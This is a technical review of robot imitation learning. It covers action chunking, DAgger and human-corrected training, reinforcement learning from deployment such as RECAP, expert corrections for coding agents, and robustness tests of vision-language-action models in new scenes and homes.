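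More data strengthened the effect. With 200 demonstrations from the history-dependent script, long-memory policies still did poorly at execution horizons below 4. With 1,000, the best policies remembered 12 to 20 frames, executed fewer than 4 actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so the 2.6-point difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The best long-memory result was also chosen from more settings. The evidence is therefore stronger for the shift towards shorter chunks than for the gain in peak success.

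Two real tasks gave a similar picture. In one, a two-armed robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a paper slip into a bag barely wider than the slip. Zeng and colleagues collected more than 500 demonstrations of each and ran 20 trials per setting:

| Frames remembered | Actions executed at a time | Pill task | Bag task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
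| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |
| 12 | 2 | 75% | 75% |

At the best setting for each memory length, policies that remembered eight frames had three more successes than those that remembered two in the pill task and one more in the bag task, margins too small to establish a difference. The evidence that the better chunk length depends on memory length is more convincing, because in each task policies that remembered two frames did better with long chunks and those that remembered eight did better with short ones. Policies that remembered twelve frames did worse than those that remembered eight at the short horizon, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data a longer memory needs.

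### What the disagreement turns on

The amount of data explains much of the conflict between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of Zeng and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations in their Tool Hang experiments, and Zeng and colleagues also found that chunks helped clones of a memoryless expert when there were 100 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations at which chunks stop helping probably varies between tasks, so 200 is not a general threshold. Running Tool Hang with 1,000 demonstrations from Zhang and colleagues' expert would directly test whether the amount of data explains the conflict.

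Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the Tool Hang expert was not as memoryless as it seemed. It succeeded only about 70% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues kept only its successes. If an expert acts partly at random, this filtering can make the remaining actions depend on hidden information. But if the expert's action is a fixed function of the state, discarding failures removes some states from the data without changing the action in any state that remains. The small dataset is therefore the more convincing explanation.

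The kind of expert matters most when the data comes from people, who pause, hesitate and follow plans that the camera can't see. A two-frame policy can't infer how long it has waited, however much data it is trained on. Here Zeng and colleagues recommend trying four to eight frames with shorter execution horizons. Lazzati and colleagues found that policies with a full history usually did very poorly, but they had only 50 demonstrations per task in Libero and on the real arm. With so few, chunks or delays may still be the better choice.

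Results also depend on how the robot is controlled and at what speed. Chunks can do harm when nothing stabilises the body between observations, as in HalfCheetah. Delayed policies matched chunks at 15 to 20 actions a second but not at 50 to 60. At the higher rate, Lazzati and colleagues got much better results by treating each group of five actions as one. They suggest that people correct their movements only a few times a second, so consecutive actions recorded at high speed belong together. In Goyal's measurements, errors grew in some states and shrank in others, so the best execution horizon may change during a rollout.

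## Experiments on correcting a policy in the states it reaches

Action chunks and noisy demonstrations are meant to keep a policy close to situations covered by its training data. Dataset aggregation instead lets the policy drift, collects the situations it reaches and has the expert label them. Ross and colleagues introduced the method as DAgger, alongside their linear bound for recoverable tasks.

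### How DAgger works

DAgger begins with an empty dataset and runs for N rounds. Round i has five steps:

1. Build a driver that follows the expert with probability $\beta_i$ at each step and the current policy $\hat\pi_i$ otherwise.
2. Let this driver complete one or more rollouts of T steps, and store every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each stored situation, whoever was in control at the time.
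4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

Usually $\beta_1$ is 1, so the first round consists of normal demonstrations. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is 0 in every later round, and the policy always drives. If it drifts half a metre to the right in round 2, the dataset gains images from that position, each labelled with a steering command back to the left. After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation.

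### The no-regret guarantee

The proof treats the rounds as an online learning problem, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then finds out which situations count. In DAgger, these are the situations the policy itself reaches. With $\beta_i=0$, the loss in round i is

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The learner's regret is how much worse its choices did, on average, than the best single policy picked in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if it keeps this difference below a number $\gamma_N$ that goes to zero as N grows:

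$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\;\le\;\gamma_N$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each new round is a smaller share of the data, so with such a loss it changes the policy less.

Write $\epsilon_N$ for the minimum in the formula, the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds. The other average is the error of the N policies, each on its own situations. At least one policy does no worse than that average, so its error on its own situations is at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$. If the loss is at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the expert, the linear bound gives

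$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N)$$

where u is again the most that one wrong action can cost. Since $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as 1/N, a number of rounds proportional to $uT$, apart from logarithmic factors, brings its contribution down to a constant.

More rounds don't help if $\epsilon_N$ is large, which happens when no available policy can copy the expert across all these situations. A deep network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover modern robot policies.

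### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied joystick positions, and a linear controller learned to adjust the steering five times a second from screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

Extra laps by the expert did not improve the behaviour-cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to return from the edge of the track. DAgger's controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. An earlier method, SMILe, which picks at random among the policies from all its rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The cloned controller and DAgger's had the same form and the same amount of data, so the difference came from where the images were recorded.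 The theoretical guarantee requires far more than 15 rounds. With only a few rollouts per round, the required number grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of decisions, about 1,000 per lap.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its data, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner labelled those positions and later policies learned to jump free. On stages roughly 4,250 units long, they travelled an average of 3,030 units when the expert acted half the time in round 2, a quarter in round 3 and so on, and 2,980 when the policy always acted. Ross and colleagues suggest that the occasional expert action freed Mario and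 so produced more varied data.

The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82% without that input, 83.6% when training supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so there is less drift to correct.

### Making corrections practical

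In DAgger, the expert labels situations without being in control. In the kart game, the expert moves a joystick that has no effect on the kart. People normally steer by turning, seeing the result and adjusting, so labels given this way can be poor. Early policies are also dangerous to run on real machines. Gao and colleagues note in the *Physical AI* survey that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

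Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) addresses both problems by having a person watch the robot and take over when they judge it necessary. The person then controls the robot directly and can stop an accident. However, someone has to watch all the time, and errors too small to prompt a takeover go uncorrected. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also describes ThriftyDAgger, which limits the number of interventions and reserves them for situations that look new or risky.

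DART adds random noise to the expert's own actions instead of running the unfinished policy. It estimates how the policy's actions differ from the expert's on demonstrations, then chooses noise of a similar size and direction. If a cloned policy's steering is typically 2 degrees off but its braking is nearly right, DART mostly disturbs the steering. However, random noise rarely reproduces a persistent mistake, such as holding Mario against a wall long enough for the expert to show how to escape.

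*Learning from Fleet Experience* measured how much human-gated correction helps on real robots. Two-armed AgiBot G2 robots arranged flowers, folded T-shirts, plugged in a phone charger, assembled a stool and packed a phone box. A vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average, and in 81.0% after corrections collected on a fleet of robots. The tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 trials per task. The corrections added more human data and also changed which states it covered, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to using states the policy reached.

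On the three hardest tasks, corrections on a single robot could push success below what demonstrations alone achieved. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but success levelled off on two of these tasks and fell on the stool task. One possible reason is that there were too few people to supervise a larger fleet closely.

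### RECAP: corrections and reinforcement learning

The robotics company Physical Intelligence points out that most of a robot's practice contains no human actions, and that copying it would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. Its 2025 method, RECAP, uses this practice by estimating which actions made progress. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) argue that corrections alone are not enough because taking over from the robot disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and takeovers do little to improve overall speed.

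RECAP runs a vision-language-action model on a task, and a person labels each episode a success or a failure and sometimes intervenes. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failed episodes. The method then computes an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. Suppose that before the robot reaches for a coffee filter, the estimate is 300 steps, and after 50 steps of movement it is 220. The robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30. If the robot fumbles and the estimate is still 300 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50.

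The policy trains on all the data, including the mistakes, with an extra text input that labels an action positive if its advantage was above a threshold. Human corrections are always labeled positive. When the policy is deployed, the input is always set to positive.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras, comparing it with the same model trained only on demonstrations for each task. They measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour:

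| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso on a commercial machine | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up about 50% after two rounds |
| Cardboard boxes, folded, labelled and stacked | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled after two rounds |

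Success was about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. For the boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round before rising. For the T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts without corrections. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the demonstration-trained policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, raised success to 97%.

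A policy that already succeeds fairly often can therefore improve from outcomes alone. It is less clear how much corrections add on the harder tasks, because no comparison policy learned from corrections without the advantage labels. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, which shows endurance but doesn't give a failure rate.

### RECAP's successors in 2026

By late 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) described reinforcement learning from deployment as newly practical at scale. Researchers have since changed how much of the model they update through practice, how they calculate the labels, and how much human help the practice requires.

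RECAP retrains the whole model. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead freezes the model and trains only a small network that adjusts the model's proposed actions while the robot practises. A penalty keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals. The small network learns from the frozen model's attempts, its own attempts and human interventions. On four precise tasks, including fastening zip ties and inserting Ethernet plugs, minutes to a few hours of practice made the hardest part up to three times faster. The success rate on a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%.

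RECAP's labels depend on a network that estimates progress, and this network can memorise how its training episodes ended. *SimPT* (2026) counters this by estimating progress in each episode with a network trained on other episodes, then smoothing the estimates over time. Standard RECAP and this refined version both learned to insert an Ethernet cable from the same 1,672 episodes, 802 of which contained human interventions. Standard RECAP succeeded in 18 of 25 test scenarios, and the refined version succeeded in 24, including all of those 18. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though 25 trials give only a rough idea of the size of the gain.

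*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses human corrections to bring its policies to 81.0% success, then stops using human actions. Its method, FERT, copies only successful episodes. When a robot fails, FERT takes about three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the episode, searches successful episodes from any robot for similar stretches, and trains on those more often. On phone packing with 16 robots, success was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it.

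| Training | Mean success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 81.0% |
| The same, then RL Token's method on one robot | 85.0% |
| The same, then one round of RECAP | 85.8% |
| The same, then FERT on 16 to 96 robots | 97.3% |
| Human operators controlling the robots remotely | 80.6% |

These figures don't show which method is best, because RL Token's method used one robot and RECAP used one round, although its developers needed two rounds to improve throughput on the boxes. FERT also needs a large fleet. With eight robots, it made the policies worse on the stool and phone-packing tasks, perhaps because the fleet had too few successes to match the failures. With 96 robots, phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still labelled every outcome and reset every scene.

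### Corrections for coding agents

Software agents are safer to run than robots, and a stronger model can serve as the expert at any time. But Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* explains that DAgger's single-step labels suit these agents badly. Tests can check a finished repair but not a single action, and asking the expert at every turn means processing the whole history again each time.

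*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, by Lauffer and colleagues at Scale AI and two universities, describes a method in which a student model starts fixing a bug and an expert model takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the full history, rewritten in the expert's format, with no hint that another model produced it. In one session, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

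The training data includes only sessions whose repair passes all the tests, and the policy learns to copy only the expert's turns. A filter also removes sessions in which an agent repeats an identical action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row.

The main experiment used a student with 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

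| Additional training sessions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert sessions | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 expert sessions | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 expert sessions | 40.0% |
| The same method, but also copying the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same method, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

Training on the mixture of 2,961 sessions beat training on 3,000 expert sessions by 4 points, or 20 problems. That difference is about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the two results as independent. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models faced the same problems. The researchers report relative gains over behaviour cloning of 13% for the larger student and 14% for a smaller one with 7 billion parameters.

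Copying the student's own turns removed nearly all of the larger model's gain, even though every session ended in a working repair. The repetition filter mattered, although it discarded only 3.6% of the larger model's sessions. An agent can loop for many turns on an easy problem and still solve it, and training on such a session reinforces the loop. Corrections did not eliminate looping. Among failed attempts that ended without a repair, loops accounted for 58% before training, 54% with the best mixture and 50% with expert sessions alone.

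The method lacks DAgger's guarantee because the expert, once it takes over, reaches situations the student would not. The student's turns also go out of date as it improves, so new rounds of corrections would probably help. On-policy distillation lets the student act throughout, but it scores the student's choices by the probability the expert assigns them, and those probabilities are available for few commercial models.

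### What corrections cannot fix

A takeover doesn't show which earlier action caused the problem. If a person grabs the controls as a cup tips over, the mistake may have been the grasp three seconds before. The recorded correction shows how to steady a tipping cup but not how to grasp it better. Operators may also steady the same cup in different ways, and RECAP labels all their corrections positive, which assumes they are always good.

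Corrections can also depend on information the policy lacks, such as the internal game state that the Mario planner could read. More labels can't supply that information, which may be why expert corrections hardly changed the best execution horizon for Zeng and colleagues' short-memory policies.

As a policy improves, corrections take more operator time to collect because failures become rarer. A phone-packing robot that succeeds in 98.3% of attempts fails about once in 60. If each attempt takes three minutes, an operator would watch for about three hours to see one failure.

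Training on recent corrections can also make a policy forget older skills. DAgger limits this by keeping all its data. RECAP restarts from the pre-trained model each round and retrains on all the data collected for the task, because continuing from the last version risked gradual drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same in its version of RECAP for humanoid robots in shops. The smaller coding student needed 1,000 of its original expert sessions mixed in with the new data. But a policy refined for one task may still get worse at others. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) instead trains one general model on data from the separate RECAP policies, with labels for speed and quality. The general model matches their success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, sometimes with higher throughput.

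Keeping all the old data slows adaptation when the world changes after the last round. Suppose a kart's controller has been trained on 20 rounds of 1,000 labelled images, and the steering is then altered so that the same image calls for a different joystick position. The controller has no labels for the altered steering until someone collects a new round, and one round of the same size would supply only 1/21 of the labels. If the image doesn't reveal the change, a controller trained on squared error would then move only about 5% of the way towards the new position. Discarding the old data would let it adapt at once, but would also remove every example of a recovery that still works.

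## Tests of robots with new objects, layouts and homes

Corrections teach a robot to handle the states it reaches in the places where people correct it, but a household robot also has to work with tables, cups and rooms that are not in its training data. To test this, researchers run the same policy in its training scene and in a copy with one change, then compare the success rates. Suppose a robot puts a bowl on a plate in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 60 of 100 after someone moves the camera. Apart from chance, moving the camera caused the whole 35-point drop, including any failures from drift that the move set off.

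### Seven kinds of change

Developers of vision-language-action models usually report success rates on Libero, the set of simulated household tasks that Lazzati and colleagues also used. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that Libero's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that objects are moved by a hardly visible amount. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating motions from its training data.

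*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 harder variants of LIBERO tasks. Each changes one of seven things: the layout of the objects, the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image quality. In tests of ten models with these kinds of change, camera position and starting pose lowered success the most. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, moving the camera cut success from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the starting pose cut it to 6.6%. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed, but a new background lowered its success by only 4.7 points.

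The recorded action is still correct when the camera moves or the background changes. Moving the camera does more harm than a new background because it changes where everything appears in the image, so a network that has learned to link image positions to arm movements reaches for the wrong place. Fei and colleagues describe the camera changes as modest, although some doubled the camera's distance or swung it far around the scene.

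A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because it moves with the hand and its view hardly depends on where the outside camera stands. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera completely, three models still succeeded in between 43% and 67% of runs using the wrist view. Blacking out both cameras brought success close to zero.

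The results for starting poses are also relevant to compounding error. An unusual starting pose puts the arm where the policy's own accumulated errors might have taken it, while the rest of the scene stays the same. A policy that fails from such a pose would probably also struggle to recover from its own mistakes.

### Memorised motions

Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two groups. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to five of the models. Moving the object the robot had to pick up significantly lowered the success rate, which suggests that the models had learned where the object usually is rather than how to find it.

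Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by instructing a robot arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air at the bottle's usual position. When they moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

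This can happen when the bottle stands in nearly the same place in every recording, because a policy that looks for the bottle and a policy that always reaches for that place fit the recordings equally well. More recordings with the same layout can't distinguish the two policies.

Instructions can become redundant in the same way. If each recorded scene comes with only one instruction, the image already determines the task, so the network can fit the training data without using the words. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank and found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on one group of Libero tasks, though much worse on the longest tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a familiar scene, the success rate fell almost to zero because the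 arm tended to carry out the original task.

A policy's score can stay stable under rewording because it interprets paraphrases correctly or because it ignores language. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and ACT, the chunking method from 2023, on 100 demonstrations for each of the 28 tasks in a simulated benchmark, then altered the instructions. ACT's success hardly changed even when they replaced the instruction with random words, so it had probably learned to ignore the text. On two-arm tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its original success with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction and 91% with random words, so it did use the instruction but performed poorly with wording it hadn't learned.

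### Scores in late 2026

Newer models perform much better under most of these changes. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO-VLA, whose main network has two billion parameters. It processes image patches and words together, without first passing images through a separate vision network. The table compares its success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent, with those of older models. The column for varied data shows OpenVLA-OFT after Fei and colleagues trained it further on recordings that contained many such changes.

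| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied data | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
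| Layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 82.4 |
| All tasks | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 |

NEO-VLA performs worst when the starting pose or layout changes, because the robot then has to move differently, not just recognise a familiar scene from a new angle. Small gaps between models' scores on these tests are weak evidence that one model is better, because research groups use different training data and simulator settings.

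Fan and colleagues link NEO-VLA's robustness under camera changes to its early layers, which hold fine spatial detail. When they replaced the contents of one layer with those from another scene, errors in the arm's movement grew most when that layer was an early one. But the model also receives data about the camera's lens and orientation, and its training recordings include thousands of camera views, either of which could account for part of its robustness.

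Fan and colleagues report success rates on LIBERO-PRO of only 3.0% for NEO-VLA and 20.8% for π0.5 when objects start in different positions. NEO-VLA can still score 82.4% in the layout category of LIBERO-Plus because that category also includes scenes in which the target stays in place and only extra objects appear. The two benchmarks may also move objects by different distances.

Changed goals are equally difficult. In LIBERO-PRO's tests, NEO-VLA succeeded in 98.0% of tasks with reworded instructions. When the target object or action was new, it succeeded in 6.3% and π0.5 in 0.8%. High scores on reworded instructions are therefore weak evidence that a robot will follow an instruction to do something different.

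### Several changes at once

A new home differs from the training scenes in many ways at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes and found that it consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the two effects were independent. For example, if a policy always succeeds in the original scene, but succeeds in 80% of runs after one change and 60% after another, it would succeed in 48% of runs with both changes if their effects were independent. Tests of single changes can therefore overstate how well a policy will do in a real home.

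Colosseum V2 includes a condition that combines all its changes, and Morgan and colleagues regard this combination as the hardest a model may face. Their results for single changes show that the harm depends on the task. Randomising the objects' starting positions cut π0.5's success by 12.9% in tasks with one arm and by 51.4% in tasks with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that coordinating two arms demands more spatial reasoning, but the robots also received different kinds of commands in the two sets of tasks.

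### Where long tasks go wrong

A success rate doesn't show which stage of a household chore failed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tracked the stages of four simulated kitchen tasks, including washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They compared pairs of runs that had the same kitchen, starting state and random seed, and differed only in lighting, camera angle, robot base position or image sharpness. The policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 73.8% of unchanged runs.

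Blur did its damage early. To locate it, Wang and colleagues looked at pairs in which the unchanged run succeeded and the blurred one failed:

| Blur | Success | Share of these failures before the first stage was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| Medium | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| Strong | 0% | 100% |

Moving the robot's base caused failures later in the task. The largest displacement, typically about 10 centimetres in each direction along with some rotation, lowered success by 26.3 points. In two thirds of the new failures, the robot had already completed at least one stage. The decisive mistake may have come earlier than the recorded failure, because the method records only the first stage that the robot didn't complete. For example, a poor grasp can go unnoticed until the robot tries to put the object down.

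Wang and colleagues also compare weak blur with a moderate camera rotation, which both lowered success by 18.8 points. With blur, 8 of the 22 new failures (36.4%) came before the end of the first stage, compared with 4 of 21 (19.0%) with the camera rotation. With so few failures, this difference could easily be due to chance. The steady trend from weak to strong blur is better evidence that such changes can affect the stage at which a policy fails.

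Pairing also reveals effects that cancel out in the success rate. Turning the camera by up to two degrees left the overall rate unchanged, but 8 of 80 runs changed outcome: four went from success to failure and four from failure to success. The same seed otherwise reproduces the same actions, so the camera change must have caused these reversals. A tiny difference in the image can evidently grow enough during a long rollout to change the outcome. A robot that passes one test in a new kitchen may therefore fail the next after a barely visible change.

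These results describe one policy. Wang and colleagues considered two others, but one succeeded in only one of 40 unchanged runs and the other in two, so their success rates could hardly fall further.

### From simulated tables to real ones

Researchers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but a simulator's physics is only approximate. Morgan and colleagues repeated five simulated tasks on a real arm with an ACT policy, running 20 trials of each task under each of seven conditions. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones. The match improved when they expressed each success rate as a share of the rate under unchanged conditions. Simulated and real results then differed by 12.3 percentage points on average.

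A simulator can therefore usefully estimate how much a new table colour will lower a robot's success rate, even when it poorly predicts the success rate itself. This check covered one policy and mostly visual changes. Colosseum V2 models only rigid objects and doesn't fully capture uncertain friction, so it leaves out much of what makes laundry difficult.

In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested physical changes on a humanoid robot that had to carry a box from a bed to a distant table. They adapted π0.5 to plan the walking and head movements first, then the waist and finally the arms, so that the arms would not have to compensate for a badly placed body. The adapted model and the original π0.5 learned from the same 120 demonstrations. The scores below are averages over ten runs and give partial credit for each part of the task, so they are not success rates.

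| Condition | HAF-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Dim lighting | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Smaller box | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Target table moved 30 cm | 73.3% | 40.0% |

As in the simulations, layout changes lowered scores more than lighting changes. When the table was moved, HAF-VLA lost 13.3 points and π0.5 lost 30.0, which suggests that planning the walk first, as HAF-VLA does, helps the robot adjust its route. Each score comes from only ten runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. HAF-VLA was no more robust than π0.5 in a laundry task with an unfamiliar chair near the robot's path, where both models lost 26.7 points.

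A robot may also have to apply a known skill to a different object. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a small real robot to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by five centimetres. The π0.5 model performed both tasks almost perfectly, but failed when told to rotate the banana. In the training data, the robot always moved the banana and always rotated the carrot, so the network could choose the movement from the object alone.

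Their own model, w²VLA, uses a frozen vision-language model to mark where the named object is and takes the skill as a separate input. During training, they also hid the detailed visual features half of the time, to stop the policy from inferring the skill from the object's appearance. This model could reliably rotate the banana. It needs each instruction split into a skill and an object, and for longer requests another model has to produce a list of these pairs.

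### Thirty rented homes

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported a much larger real-world test on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its robots there without new training (Adcock, 2026). The robots, controlled by a model called Helix 2.5, had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, the same kind of model succeeded in 9% of trials.

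Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, a term that usually means doing something without specific training for it. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese news outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), reports that the model had no data from the 30 homes and had learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere. The chore data also did not include the toys, towels and bedding used in the trials. The trial therefore tested known skills in new surroundings with new objects, which is a different problem from the changed goals in LIBERO-PRO.

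Depending on the task, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel completely and place it in a basket, or leave a bed flat with the pillows and duvet corners in the top third. Partial success earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Under these strict rules, 56% is more impressive than it would be under HAF-VLA's partial-credit scoring.

Even so, the robots failed in 44% of trials. If a robot had a 56% chance of success at each of the three chores, independently, it would complete all three on only about 18% of visits. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) also sees a substantial gap between these demonstrations and dependable household work.

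The comparison between 56% and 9% isolates the effect of pretraining well, because both versions had the same architecture, training settings and chore data, and Figure reset the scenes in the same way for both. But the weaker version began with random weights, whereas many robot models, including Figure's earlier Helix 02, start from a network already trained on images and text. The trial therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual pretraining on images and text.

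Figure's dataset of human behaviour, Index, may also have contained people doing the same chores. 爱范儿 reports that no task in the trial made up more than 1.90% of the dataset. That could still be more than 900 hours a day, since 腾讯科技 puts the rate of collection at about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day.

The number of homes limits how precisely the results can predict success in other homes. If all 420 trials were independent, the standard error of the success rate would be 2.4 percentage points. If every trial within a home had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 30 observations, and the standard error would be about 9 points. The actual standard error is probably between these values, because a narrow bedroom or a low bed affects every attempt in that home.

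Figure ran the evaluation blind, which reduces bias in scoring, but chose the homes and chores itself. All the homes were in one region, and the robots started from scenes that staff had prepared. The overall rate of 56% could also combine nearly constant success with towels and frequent failure with beds. A trial in homes chosen by an outside group, with results for each chore and each home, would be more informative than more trials in the same 30 homes.

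### Varied data, randomised simulation and broad pretraining

One remedy is to train on the expected changes. Fei and colleagues used software to generate more than 20,000 successful recordings with varied scenes, then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Success under camera changes rose by 37.2 points, but success from new starting poses rose by only 8.6. The test variants came from the same automated process, so the result mainly shows that the policy can handle further examples of changes its developers anticipated.

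This is a form of domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary a simulator's colours, lighting, camera positions or physics during training. If a table's height differs in every episode, a fixed arm movement no longer works and the policy has to estimate the height from the image. With enough variation, the policy may treat the real world as one more version of the simulator. But engineers can vary only what the simulator models, so randomising wall colours doesn't teach a robot how a wet towel folds.

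Fan and colleagues used the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 to test policies in randomised scenes after training them in tidy ones. FastWAM's success rate fell from 77.8% in tidy scenes to 1.9% in randomised ones, π0.5's from 70.7% to 46.0% and NEO-VLA's from 75.8% to 69.4%. FastWAM therefore went from the best of the three to the worst.

Broad pretraining probably explains part of NEO-VLA's advantage, provided later training doesn't erase what the model learned. When Fan and colleagues continued training NEO-VLA on robot actions alone, it lost the ability to produce valid text and succeeded in only 10.7% of randomised scenes. When they mixed in questions about images and text, it succeeded in 69.4%. Training on actions alone had apparently overwritten general visual knowledge that the robot needed in unfamiliar scenes.

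Colosseum V2 also compared models. Visual changes lowered the success of ACT, which had no pretraining, by about 29% on average, and that of the pretrained π0.5 by 8% to 10%. But ACT did better in unchanged scenes, succeeding on 29.2% of one-armed tasks and 44.5% of two-armed ones, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. A pretrained policy can therefore lose little when the scene changes and still fail most of the time. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may have needed more than 100 demonstrations per task, though the two models' training settings also differed.

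The number of places in the data matters, not just the number of recordings. A thousand recordings from one kitchen show a single counter height, while a thousand spread evenly across a hundred kitchens can show as many as a hundred. Collecting robot data in so many homes is expensive, so companies are turning to recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units, to build a large and varied dataset for pretraining.

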